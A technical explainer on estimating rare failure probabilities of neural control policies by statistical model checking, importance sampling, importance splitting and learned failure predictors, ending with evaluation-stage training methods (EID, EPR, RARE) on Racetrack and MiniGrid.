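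A policy also has to fail much less often than the claimed bound to pass reliably. One that fails in 1 run out of 2,000 satisfies "below 10⁻³", but it gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A policy that fails in 1 run out of 10,000 passes 74% of the time.

The upper bound can mislead if someone uses it as an estimate of p. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that an analyst who puts the 95% bound into further calculations may make worse decisions, and recommend a Bayesian calculation based on everything known beforehand. The starting assumption matters a great deal when the data contain no failures. If every value of p is equally plausible at first, 1,000 runs without a failure give an average p of about 0.001. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" assumption, gives 0.0005. An analyst who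 knows from similar policies that failures occur about once in 10,000 runs would get a still lower value. Such knowledge is often limited for a new neural policy, and a regulator may prefer a bound that does not depend on it.

### The cost of relative accuracy

To compare two policies or to work out expected damage, the analyst needs an estimate of p, and its error should be small compared with p itself. An error of 0.001 is negligible if p is 0.3 and useless if p is 0.0001. A relative error r means that the estimate is off by at most r · p. The estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so the normal approximation requires

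z · √(p(1 − p)/n) = r · p

and solving for n gives

n = z²(1 − p) / (p · r²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 10⁻⁴ and r = 10%, the analyst needs about 3.8 million runs.

For small p, the expected number of failures in the sample, n · p, is close to z²/r², or 384 for a relative error of 10%. The analyst has to keep simulating until roughly that many runs have failed, so dividing p by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten.

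Even a rough estimate can take more runs than training. The humanoid policy in the study by Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 training runs. A test of 300,000 runs would have had about a 6.5% chance of showing no falls. To get within a factor of three of the true probability with 95% confidence, plain sampling needed 510,000 runs. This agrees with a hand calculation, in which 510,000 runs contain 4.6 falls on average and the chance of seeing fewer than two, which would make the estimate more than three times too low, is about 5%.

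Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 runs of plain sampling, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. If the runs were split equally, each policy got 10,000, and a policy that falls once in 110,000 runs has a 91% chance of completing 10,000 without a fall.

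### Why an error bound of 0.01 is too coarse

An estimate meets the Racetrack study's guarantee of ε = 0.01 if it is within 0.01 of the true crash probability p. Estimates of 0 and 0.005 would both meet it for a policy that never crashes and for one that crashes in 1 run out of 200 (p = 0.005). An estimate of 0 with an error of at most 0.01 therefore doesn't distinguish the two policies, although the second would crash about 5 times in 1,000 trips.

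The runs may contain more information than this statement. In the 9,701 runs that Clopper–Pearson requires in advance for ε = 0.01, the policy with p = 0.005 crashes about 49 times and is practically certain to crash at least once. The interval computed from the actual count is roughly 0.004 to 0.007 after 49 crashes, and 0 to 0.0004 after none. The analyst should report this interval because it clearly separates the two policies.

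Methods that stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough lose this advantage. When the crash probability p is 0.005 and the target half-width ε is 0.01, the normal approximation requires only about 190 runs, and 38% of batches that size contain no crash.

### An interval of width zero

The benchmark results for PyDSMC, published in 2025, contain an extreme case. For the Minigrid task, Gros and colleagues give a collision probability of 0.0 with a 95% interval of [0.0; 0.0], and state that the interval reached its target width after 1,000 runs. The tool chose the normal method, which computes

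X̂ ± z · s/√k

from the sample mean X̂, the sample standard deviation s and the number of runs k. If no run contains a collision, every recorded value is 0. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0, and the formula gives [0; 0] for any k, even for 2 runs.

*single event*, a note on this situation, explains that the usual standard error cannot be used when no events occur. It recommends exact binomial probabilities instead, and sets the upper limit at the value of p for which seeing no events has probability 0.025. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for 1,000 runs it is 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.0037. It is higher than the 0.0030 above because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error in each direction instead of 5% in one.

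If the true collision probability is 1 in 10,000, about 90% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no collision. In each of those batches the interval collapses to [0; 0] and misses the true value, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value less than 10% of the time.

The collapse of the normal interval to zero width can also stop sampling before the first failure, because a zero-width interval satisfies any precision target. PyDSMC's relative-error condition is u − ℓ ≤ ε · (ℓ + u), where ℓ and u are the ends of the interval. The normal interval satisfies it immediately when both ends are 0. If ℓ is 0 and u is positive, no ε below 1 satisfies the condition, so a sound method with a relative target has to keep sampling at least until the first failure.

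The policy may be very safe. The collision interval met its target after 1,000 runs, but the tool kept simulating for the other properties. The width of the run-length interval implies about 249,000 runs in total. If none of these contained a collision, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the collision probability would be about 0.000015. The published values seem to be rounded to two decimals, so they would also be compatible with up to six collisions.

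Gros and colleagues used the estimate of zero collisions to argue that the agent often stands still until time runs out. That argument still holds after the correction, because the agent failed to reach the goal in 51% of runs and a collision probability of 0.0037 would account for less than 1% of those failures. The error would matter to a reader who took the interval as proof that the agent never collides.

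The interval for the goal-reaching probability in MountainCar, [1.0; 1.0], has the same defect at the upper end of the probability scale. For 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval has a lower bound of 0.9963.

A sound interval would have required no extra runs here, because Clopper–Pearson needs about 1,600 for the target half-width of 0.025 and the tool simulated far more. Yet Gros and colleagues switch off the sound methods in the crash-probability example for version 0.3.9 of the package, which dates from July 2026.

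### Failures that no number of runs can show

The calculations so far assume that a failure has positive probability in the simulated chain. More runs will then eventually find it, and the rule of three indicates how many runs that may take. But no number of runs will reveal a failure that has probability 0 in the chain, either because the simulator does not include it or because no run from the chosen start states can reach it.

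The driver that cuts the corner diagonally in the four-state example never crashes from its start cell. A billion runs would give an upper bound of 3 in a billion on its crash probability, which is correct for that start. Suppose the same network accelerates east whenever the car is stationary in the corner cell. A car placed there at rest would drive into the wall every time, but no run from the original start visits that state.

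The network trained from the start line on the Ring track could not handle the upper part of the track, but only runs that began in other cells revealed this. The Racetrack benchmark also contains no other vehicles, so sampling from it cannot reveal collisions with them.

Random start positions can make an otherwise unreachable failure possible, though improbable. If the car always crashes from one of 550 road cells and each run begins in a random cell, the crash probability is at least 1/550. A sample of 1,000 runs then has at most about a 16% chance of missing the fault. If every run begins at the same start line, the car might never reach that cell, however many runs are made.

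If no sampled run fails, the failure may be either improbable or impossible in the simulated chain. The analyst therefore has to check what the list of start states and the model itself leave out. Targeted searches for rare failures can have the same limits. Uesato and colleagues searched for starting situations that lead to failure, but only within the distribution the environment defines, so they would also miss failures that arise only from situations outside it. Whether the simulator matches the real world is a further question.

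### When plain sampling is enough

The problem is modest for the many applications that can tolerate one failure in 1,000 runs. Showing that the failure probability is below 10⁻³ takes 2,995 runs without a failure, which is about two hours even at the humanoid's speed. In Gross's example, a robot must reach its goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99, and showing this takes only 299 such runs.

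Uesato and colleagues' second test case supports this reply. Their simulated racing car hit a wall about once in 1,000 runs in the median case, and plain sampling needed 11,000 runs to estimate the risk within a factor of three. Many learned policies fail far more often. The policy for ProcGrid Traffic Gym crashed in 8% of runs, and on two of the three Racetrack maps the crash probability exceeded 0.5 over large areas. A few hundred ordinary runs are enough to reject policies like these.

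Whether a failure probability of 10⁻³ is tolerable depends on how many runs the policy will make once deployed. A delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day would fail about once every 20 days at that rate, which its owner might accept. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would have about 50 failures a day. If the operator could accept only one failure a year across the fleet, the failure probability per trip could be at most about 5 in 100 million, and supporting that claim would take about 55 million runs without a failure.

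Uesato and colleagues suppose that one car accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without a fault. They conclude that the manufacturer would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. Even if no accident occurred in those miles, the manufacturer would have only 63% confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 100 million miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

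## Methods for estimating rare failures

In almost all of the 55 million clean runs needed for the robot fleet, no robot would come close to a failure. Rare-event simulation techniques focus more of the computation on runs where one does. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) names two main approaches. Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator so that failures become common, then corrects the result for this change. Importance splitting keeps the true probabilities and restarts runs from states close to a failure.

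### Importance sampling on a more slippery road

In Racetrack, an analyst can raise the probability of a slip, a step on which the steering fails, from 0.2 to 0.5 in the simulator and leave the network as it is. The car then crashes more often, so the raw share of crashes is too high. To correct it, the analyst multiplies each crash by a weight, which is the probability of the run's slips on the real road divided by their probability on the altered one. Each slip contributes a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each step without a slip contributes 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A run of 10 steps with 6 slips therefore has the weight

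(0.4)⁶ · (1.6)⁴ ≈ 0.027

As a check, the probability of exactly 6 slips in 10 steps is 0.0055 on the real road and 0.205 on the altered one, which again gives a ratio of 0.027. The network's choices do not affect the weight, because a frozen policy takes the same action in the same state on both roads.

The proof that the corrected estimate is unbiased takes one line. Let p(τ) and q(τ) be the probabilities of a run τ on the real and the altered road, and let X(τ) be 1 if the run crashes and 0 if not. The average weighted outcome on the altered road is

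Σ q(τ) · (p(τ)/q(τ)) · X(τ) = Σ p(τ) · X(τ) = P(◇ crashed)

Any altered probability q cancels, as long as every crash that can happen on the real road can also happen on the altered one. A slip probability of 1 would break this condition, because crashes that involve a successful steering step could not occur.

The choice of q does not change the average of the estimate, but it greatly affects the spread. Suppose a policy drives a ten-step route and crashes if and only if at least six steps are slips, so that the crash probability on the real road is 0.00637. The table shows how many runs the analyst needs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, using the normal approximation.

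| Slip probability in the simulator | Share of runs that crash | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (plain sampling) | 0.6% | 59,900 |
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 1,070 |
| 0.6 | 63.3% | 790 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 25,400 |
| 0.95 | 99.99% | 298,000 |

A high crash rate in the simulator does not indicate a good estimate. With a simulated slip probability of 0.95, nearly every run crashes, yet the method needs five times as many runs as plain sampling for the same accuracy. About 86% of the real crash probability comes from runs with exactly six slips, but only about 1 simulated run in 1,000 has exactly six, and each of these has a weight of 5.7. A batch of 500 runs has a 62% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate is typically about a seventh of the true value.

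Long runs cause a similar problem. Suppose the car first drives along a straight where slips do no harm. At a slip probability of 0.5, each of these steps still multiplies the average squared weight by 0.2²/0.5 + 0.8²/0.5 = 1.36. After about 12 harmless steps, the advantage over plain sampling is gone. After 40, the factor is about 220,000, and the analyst needs some 5,300 times as many runs as with plain sampling. Raising the slip probability only where slips matter avoids this, since a step with unchanged probabilities contributes a factor of 1.

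### The ideal alteration and its approximations

Let u(s) be the crash probability from state s. If the analyst multiplies the probability of each transition from s to s′ by u(s′)/u(s), every run crashes. The ratios along a run multiply to 1/u(start), so every run has weight u(start), and a single run gives the exact crash probability. In the four-state corner example, u is 0.2 at both the start and the corner. This change therefore leaves the transitions from the start unchanged and makes the steering fail every time in the corner, so each crash has weight 0.2.

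Sampling would be unnecessary if u were known exactly, but even a rough approximation of u is useful. *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network-Driven Importance Sampling* (2026) applies this rule to Markov chains and trains a neural network to approximate u.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a network that chooses disturbances at each step according to the current state. Because most early runs are safe, training also gives some credit to runs that come close to a failure. They tested the method on a pendulum, a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000, so the 50,000 runs of one trial would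 contain only one to three failures under plain sampling. The learned method's average error was between 6% and 18% of the true value, compared with between 28% and 81% for plain sampling.

For the pendulum, plain sampling would need about 9 million runs to match the 6% error, roughly 180 times as many as this method. This figure is uncertain because the "true" value came from 10 million plain runs with only about 196 failures, which gives it a standard error of 7%. The method needs only a system's outputs, so it could also test a neural policy. However, most of the controllers in these tests follow hand-written rules, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how well that would work.

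The pendulum also shows how importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. Delecki and colleagues compared their method with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly refits the altered distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, yet they varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so an analyst who judged them by their spread would have trusted them.

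If the altered distribution rarely produces some kind of failure that matters on the real road, the few samples of it have very large weights. The estimate then varies widely or, if no such sample turns up, comes out too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns of it for agents built on language models, where failures can have probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

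### Importance splitting

Importance splitting needs a score for how near a state is to a crash, and a rising series of levels of this score that ends with the crash itself. For a braking car, the score could compare the braking distance with the number of free cells ahead. The version with a fixed number of runs per level works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the start. Stop each one when it reaches the first level and save its state, meaning the position and velocity.
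2. Start 1,000 new runs, each from a saved state picked at random and with fresh random numbers. Save the states in which they reach the second level.
3. Continue in the same way up to the crash.
4. Multiply the fractions of runs that reached each next level.

Restarting a simulation from a saved state is valid because the future of a Markov chain depends only on its current state. If the policy network has memory, the simulator must also save that memory.

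The product of the fractions of runs that reach each level is an unbiased estimate of the crash probability, provided that every crash passes through every level. A run from state s, which crashes with probability u(s), either reaches the next level in some state S or misses it. If a miss counts as 0, the average of u(S) is u(s), because a run can crash only by passing through the next level. The fraction of runs that reach the level, times the average u of the saved states, therefore equals on average the mean u of the states where the runs began. Repeating this argument up to the crash, where u = 1, shows that the product equals u(start) on average.

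Suppose the crash probability is 10⁻⁶ and there are six levels, each of which a run reaches from the one before with probability 0.1. With 1,000 runs per level, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 · 1,000) = 0.009. The six add up to 0.054, so the relative standard error of the product is √0.054, or about 23%. For the same error, plain sampling would need

n = 1/(10⁻⁶ · 0.054) ≈ 18.5 million

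runs, compared with 6,000 partial runs for splitting.

The 23% is a best case, because it assumes that the chance of reaching the next level is 0.1 from every saved state. If one saved car is fast and the others are slow, most later successes may come from the fast one. The final estimate then depends heavily on how many fast cars the first 1,000 runs happened to produce.

According to *Model Checking as Control* (2015), the variance is smallest when the levels are spaced so that their probabilities are essentially equal. If the first five levels had probability 0.4 each, the last step would need a probability of about 0.0001. With 1,000 runs at that step, there is a 91% chance that none succeeds, which makes the estimate 0.

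Adaptive splitting chooses the levels from the samples, for example by setting each level so that a fixed share of the samples passes it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of this method to language models. After each level, the method discards the samples that fell below it, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random so that they differ.

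### What a neural policy changes

In a hand-written model, it is often easy to see how close the system is to failure. For a plant that fails when all four of its pumps are broken, the score is the number of broken pumps. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) is about deriving such a score automatically from the model.

With a neural policy, the model specifies where the walls are but not where the network will drive. A car two cells from a wall may be safe if the network brakes reliably there, while a car on open road may be about to enter a region where the network always turns the wrong way. A score based on distance would stay low for the second car until just before the crash, so the last level would again be badly spaced. The ideal score is u(s), which also gives the ideal alteration for importance sampling, so the analyst has to guess or learn it.

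Splitting results can depend heavily on the score. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) estimates the chance that a major Atlantic current begins to collapse, which ranged from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ depending on the noise in the model. With a simple score, no copy reached the event in any of the 100 splitting runs at the lower noise levels, so the estimate was 0. A score learned from data did best at every noise level tested, though its error was still well above the theoretical minimum.

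The modes tool offers importance splitting for models written in Modest or JANI. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* lists two variants, the fixed-effort scheme described above and RESTART, which works within a single run. When a RESTART run rises to a new level, the simulator splits it into several copies with correspondingly smaller weights, and it ends an extra copy that falls back below the level where it began. A refinement lets copies fall some levels further before the simulator ends them.

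### Learned failure predictors

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network that takes a starting situation x and returns an estimate f(x) of the probability that a neural policy fails from there. In their racing car experiment, x is the shape of the track, and in their humanoid experiment it is the initial position of the joints.

The finished policy fails too rarely to provide training examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records from the policy's training, when earlier, weaker versions failed often. The predictor also receives the stage of training and, where the policy explored at random, the amount of randomness. The approach assumes that weak versions fail in the same kinds of situation as the final one. The absolute size of f matters less, because doubling f everywhere would not change the ranking of the starting situations.

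The search for a failure drew a batch of starting situations, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted failure probability f, and repeated this until the policy failed. In the median case, this took 5 runs for the car and 33 for the humanoid, compared with 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. A simpler method, which reruns the situations that caused failures during training, took about 10,000 runs for the humanoid. It found no failures for one policy, because that policy had learned to handle all of those situations.

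To estimate the failure probability P, the analyst needs to choose starting situations at random and weight the results. It may seem best to choose them in proportion to f, but that gains nothing. If p(x) is the true probability of a start and q(x) the altered one, the average squared outcome is

Σ p(x)² · f(x) / q(x)

The sum equals P when q(x) = p(x) · f(x)/P, exactly as in plain sampling. It is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). The square root arises because the analyst controls only the starting state, and even a dangerous one may not lead to failure.

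Suppose the failure probability f is 0.04 for 1% of starts and 0.0001 for the rest. The square-root rule draws the dangerous starts 17% of the time and needs about 3.5 times fewer runs than plain sampling. Sampling in proportion to f would draw them 80% of the time, leaving too few runs for the other 99% of starts.

To sample from this distribution, Uesato and colleagues draw a start from the true distribution and accept it with probability √f(x). This adds almost no computation, because evaluating the predictor takes much less than running the policy. To get within a factor of three of the true probability with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 runs for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid, which is 14 and 34 times fewer than plain sampling. The gain is much smaller than for finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Choosing among 50 saved humanoid policies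 with these estimates was more than three times as reliable as choosing with plain sampling.

If the predictor assigns a low risk to a starting state from which the policy fails, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and mention two safeguards. A predictor trained on weak policies tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. The analyst can also run plain sampling in parallel and use its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

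He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a similar learned score at each step of a run to guide the choice of terrain for a four-legged robot. Under its neural policy, the robot fell in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures. They stress that the score ranks risks and is not a calibrated probability, so it can direct the sampling but cannot replace it. They also warn that multiplying the ratios of many steps can produce very large weights. The study uses the score mainly to collect training data, and it reports reductions in the failure rate, not savings in the number of runs needed for an estimate.

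### Searching for a failure without estimating its probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that a failure occurs. Only the third gives the kind of probability that statistical model checking is used to estimate.

Adaptive stress testing belongs to the second task. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances and is rewarded for causing a failure, minus a penalty for improbable disturbances. In Racetrack, it would decide when the car slips, and the penalty for a run would be the negative logarithm of the probability of its slips. In the ten-step example, the most likely crash has six slips and four normal steps in one particular order, and its probability is 0.2⁶ · 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.000026. The total crash probability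 is 0.00637, about 240 times as high, because there are 210 such orders and runs with more than six slips also crash. The probability of the failure found is therefore only a lower bound on the total. A search that finds no failure gives no upper bound, whereas the rule of three gives one for independent runs without a failure.

The results of a search for failures can still help estimate their probability. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) use adaptive stress testing to learn how a system fails. They then build an altered environment that favours these failures, sample from it and apply importance weights. The altered environment should also keep the variety of the original, or sampling would miss failures that the search did not find.

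Several newer search methods use diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances that cause failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21.34% of the generated sensor errors led to a collision. The generator covered the different kinds of collision better than the cross-entropy method, which in one scenario missed many failures in two areas and oversampled a rare kind. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports close matches to the true distribution of failures on problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. To estimate a failure probability by weighting such samples, the analyst would also need to know how likely the model is to generate each one.

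*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) explains why a search for failures must look for the right starting situations as well as the right disturbances. If a failure needs both a rare start with probability δ and a rare disturbance with probability ε, random testing takes on the order of 1/(δε) runs to find it. Choosing better disturbances does not help much unless the search also concentrates on the rare starts.

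*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers finding failures and estimating their probability, followed by formal methods.

### Which methods keep a guarantee

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but that does not limit the error of any single estimate. The Clopper–Pearson interval generally does not apply to weighted results, because they can take values other than 0 and 1. But if every possible crash has the same weight, the analyst can compute the interval for the crash rate on the altered road and multiply both ends by that weight.

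Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove a bound that holds for any fixed number of runs N. It requires an upper limit W on the weights. They get this by drawing each start from the altered distribution q with probability α and otherwise from the true distribution p. The weight is then

p / (αq + (1 − α)p) ≤ 1/(1 − α) = W

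With Z̄ as the mean weighted outcome and V as the sample variance, the true failure probability is, with confidence 1 − κ, at most

Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/κ)/N) + 7W · ln(2/κ) / (3(N − 1))

The theorem as printed extends the square root over the last term, but the proof gives this form.

The mixture also limits the damage from a bad alteration, because the analyst never needs more than about W times as many runs as with plain sampling. In the example with 40 harmless steps, tossing a fair coin before each run to choose between the two roads would reduce the penalty from a factor of 5,300 to at most about 2. Mixing separately at every step works less well, because a limit of 2 per step still allows a weight of 1,024 after ten steps.

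This method does not always need fewer runs than plain sampling. Since W is at least 1, the last term of the bound is at least 8.6/(N − 1) for κ = 0.05. Showing that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes at least 8.6 million runs, while plain sampling needs 3 million runs with no failures. The bound is more useful for precise estimates of moderately rare failures. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the exact binomial bound from plain sampling. Neither of the two systems in the study had a neural controller.

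An analyst can use a smaller W after proving that every crash on the altered road has a small weight. In the ten-step example, W can be 0.027, which reduces the last term to 0.23/(N − 1). But the proof relies on knowing that a crash takes at least six slips, which nobody can determine by inspecting a network's parameters.

The bound also requires the altered distribution to be fixed before the N runs begin. Dietrich and colleagues first explore to find the dangerous region and then sample from a fixed distribution. Delecki and colleagues include runs from all stages of learning in their estimate, so the bound does not apply. Uesato and colleagues offer no such bound. They assess their estimator's reliability by repeating it many times and comparing the results with a reference from up to 20 million plain runs. Some methods divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, and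 *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that the result then equals the true value only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

The usual confidence intervals for splitting are approximations. The ocean study repeats the procedure and assumes that the estimates follow a log-normal distribution. Bréhier's *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* analyses the accuracy of adaptive splitting in an idealised setting as the number of copies goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for 1,000 copies.

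By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ from a single pass of fixed-effort splitting therefore gives a 95% confidence lower bound of 5 · 10⁻⁸ on the crash probability. There is no similar limit on how far too low the estimate can be, and it can be too low when the score or the altered distribution misses a kind of failure.

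## Statistical model checking during training

An estimate for a finished policy helps an engineer decide whether to accept it, but it comes too late to guide training. The engineer can also pause training, freeze the current network, estimate how well it performs from different parts of the state space, and then train it more on the parts where it performs poorly. Gros and colleagues introduced these pauses, called evaluation stages, in 2021, and the extended 2023 version of their paper, *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, presents two ways to turn the estimates into training priorities.

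### From estimates to priorities

The method divides the possible start states into regions and then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the network in the usual way for a first block of runs.
2. Freeze the network, choose one representative state in each region, and estimate its value E by DSMC. E lies between 0 and 1.
3. Raise the training priority of regions with a low E.
4. Train for another block of runs and return to step 2.

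E can be the probability of reaching the goal, or the expected return rescaled so that the worst return becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. In both cases, the network still learns from the return.

In Racetrack, each free cell with the car at rest is its own region. In the MiniGrid task, a region contains every state with the agent in one particular cell, whichever way it faces and wherever the six moving obstacles are. If the region's one representative state has an obstacle right in front of the agent, the whole region will look more dangerous than it is.

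**Evaluation-based initial distribution (EID)** changes where training runs begin. Let β(J) be the probability that a run starts in region J before any adjustment. EID starts the next runs in J with probability

p(J) = (1 − E(J) + ε_p) · β(J) / Σ (1 − E(J′) + ε_p) · β(J′)

where the sum covers all regions J′, and ε_p is a small positive constant unrelated to the error bound ε. Suppose there are two equally likely regions with E = 0.9 and E = 0.3, and ε_p = 0.05. Their weights are 0.15 · 0.5 = 0.075 and 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.375, so the strong region gets 1/6 of the starts and the weak one 5/6.

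With ε_p = 0, the two regions would get 1/8 and 7/8 of the starts, and a region with E = 1 would get no further starts. A network that stops training on part of a task can lose its ability to do that part, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The 2021 version had no ε_p, and Gros and colleagues added it after finding that it made training more stable. With their setting of ε_p = 0.2, the two regions would get 1/4 and 3/4 of the starts.

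**Evaluation-based prioritised replay (EPR)** changes which experience the network learns from. Deep Q-learning stores every step of its training runs in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of these steps. Ordinary prioritised replay favours steps whose value the network predicted badly. EPR instead gives each step the priority

δ = (1 − E(J) + ε_p)^α

where J is the region in which the run began. The start region determines the priority even of steps far away from it, because a better result from that start depends on what the network does later in the run. The exponent α sets the strength of the effect. In the example, a step from the weak region is five times as likely to enter a batch as one from the strong region if α = 1, about 2.2 times as likely if α = 0.5, and equally likely if α = 0.

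Because the priorities apply to single steps, longer runs contribute more samples. If the buffer holds equally many runs from both regions, but runs from the weak region last 30 steps and those from the strong region last 10, the weak region supplies 15/16 of each batch when α = 1.

EID works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, as long as the engineer can choose the start states, whereas EPR also needs a replay buffer. Both need a varied set of start states. If every run begins in the same state, there is only one region, so EID starts all runs there and EPR gives every step the same priority. Training then proceeds as it would without evaluation stages.

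The estimates can be rough because an error only misdirects some training until the next stage. The published settings are ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.05, for which the normal approximation requires at most 385 runs per region. On a track with 550 road cells, ten stages could still take up to 2.1 million evaluation runs, about 19 times the 110,000 runs on which the network trains. Each evaluation run takes less compute than a training run because it involves no learning steps.

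### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* used Barto-big and two new Racetrack maps, Maze and River, which contain dead ends. A car that starts in a dead end must first drive away from the goal. The steering failed with probability 50% on Barto-big and River and 10% on Maze, whose long, narrow lanes already make it difficult. In MiniGrid, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it loses if it touches a wall or an obstacle.

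The researchers compared EID and EPR with four existing algorithms:

- deep Q-learning (DQN);
- DQN with ordinary prioritised replay;
- dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a state and the advantage of each action in separate parts of the network;
- advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them. It has no replay buffer, so only EID applies.

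Each method had the same number of training runs: 110,000 on Racetrack with ten evaluation stages, and 40,000 on MiniGrid with three.

In the first set of experiments, E was the expected return. With DQN on Racetrack, the evaluation stages reduced the variance of the return across cells by up to about 40%, most clearly on Maze. The average return also rose slightly, so the weak cells did not improve at the expense of the rest. Variance alone would not show this, because a policy that fails equally from every cell has a variance of 0. With dueling DQN on Maze, only the difficult cells improved, and the average over the whole map stayed about the same.

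Maps of how often each cell appeared in training on River show that EID and EPR concentrated on the difficult parts, as intended, while DQN trained fairly evenly across the cells.

In the second set of experiments, E was the goal-reaching probability. The table compares the methods that use evaluation stages to the same algorithm without them.

| Algorithm and task | Average over all cells | Average over the difficult cells |
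|---|---|---|
| DQN, Maze and River | Higher | Higher, mostly by more |
| DQN, Barto-big | No improvement | Not examined |
| Dueling DQN, Maze | About the same | Clearly higher |
| A2C, Barto-big | Clearly higher | Not examined |
| A2C, River | About the same | Not examined |
| DQN, MiniGrid | Higher | Higher, by more |
| Dueling DQN, MiniGrid | Higher with EPR, slightly lower with EID | Higher, especially with EPR |

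Evaluation stages therefore help most on maps with a few hard places that ordinary training covers poorly. A2C performed far worse than the other algorithms even with evaluation stages. It learned to drive only from cells near the goal, although EID enlarged this area.

Two features of the comparison make the gains less certain. The evaluation runs do not count towards the training budget, so the baselines had much less simulation in total. The researchers also trained each method several times and reported the best result, because deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to random seeds. This favours methods whose results vary more. For example, if one method always produces a policy with a goal-reaching probability of 0.80 and another produces 0.70 or 0.90 with equal chance, both average 0.80, but the best of five trainings will be 0.90 for the second method 97% of the time.

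### RARE: restarts and regret

EID and EPR cannot be used when every run begins on the start line. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this case with RARE, which Gros and colleagues first presented in a 2024 workshop paper. RARE saves states that the network visits during training and starts later runs from them. The idea comes from Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm that returns to the states it has seen least often.

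RARE selects states for its archive in two ways. The first selects states where the network's predicted value is far from the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. The second selects unfamiliar states. A network learns to imitate a randomly initialised network on the states seen so far, and a large imitation error marks a state as unfamiliar. Before each evaluation stage, the program reduces the archive to a fixed number of dissimilar states (between 127 and 292 on the Racetrack maps and 17 in MiniGrid). DSMC then estimates E for these states and for the real start states.

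The second change concerns what counts as weak. EID gives the most practice to the states with the lowest E, even if no policy could do better there. RARE uses the regret, which is the gap between the best achievable value and the current one. Since the best achievable value is unknown, the program estimates the regret as

R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E(s)

where E_best(s) is the highest estimate from earlier stages for any state close to s, or 1 if there is none.

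Suppose the road into an alley is so slippery that even the best driver succeeds from there with probability only 0.40, and an earlier stage has measured this value. The current policy succeeds with probability 0.38 from the alley and 0.60 from a second state, and an earlier network reached 0.90 from a state near the second one. With ε_p = 0.2, EID gives the alley a weight of 0.82 and the second state 0.60. Using the regret instead gives weights of 0.22 and 0.50, so most of the practice goes to the second state, where the policy has more room to improve.

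The estimated regret can also be low in states where the policy is weak. If every version of the network has reached the goal from some state with probability 0.1, E_best is about 0.1 and the estimated regret is about 0, although a good policy might reach the goal with probability 0.9. After the first stage, only ε_p and any improvement spreading from neighbouring states keep such a state in training. Distance is also a crude guide, since two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close together but may have very different best values.

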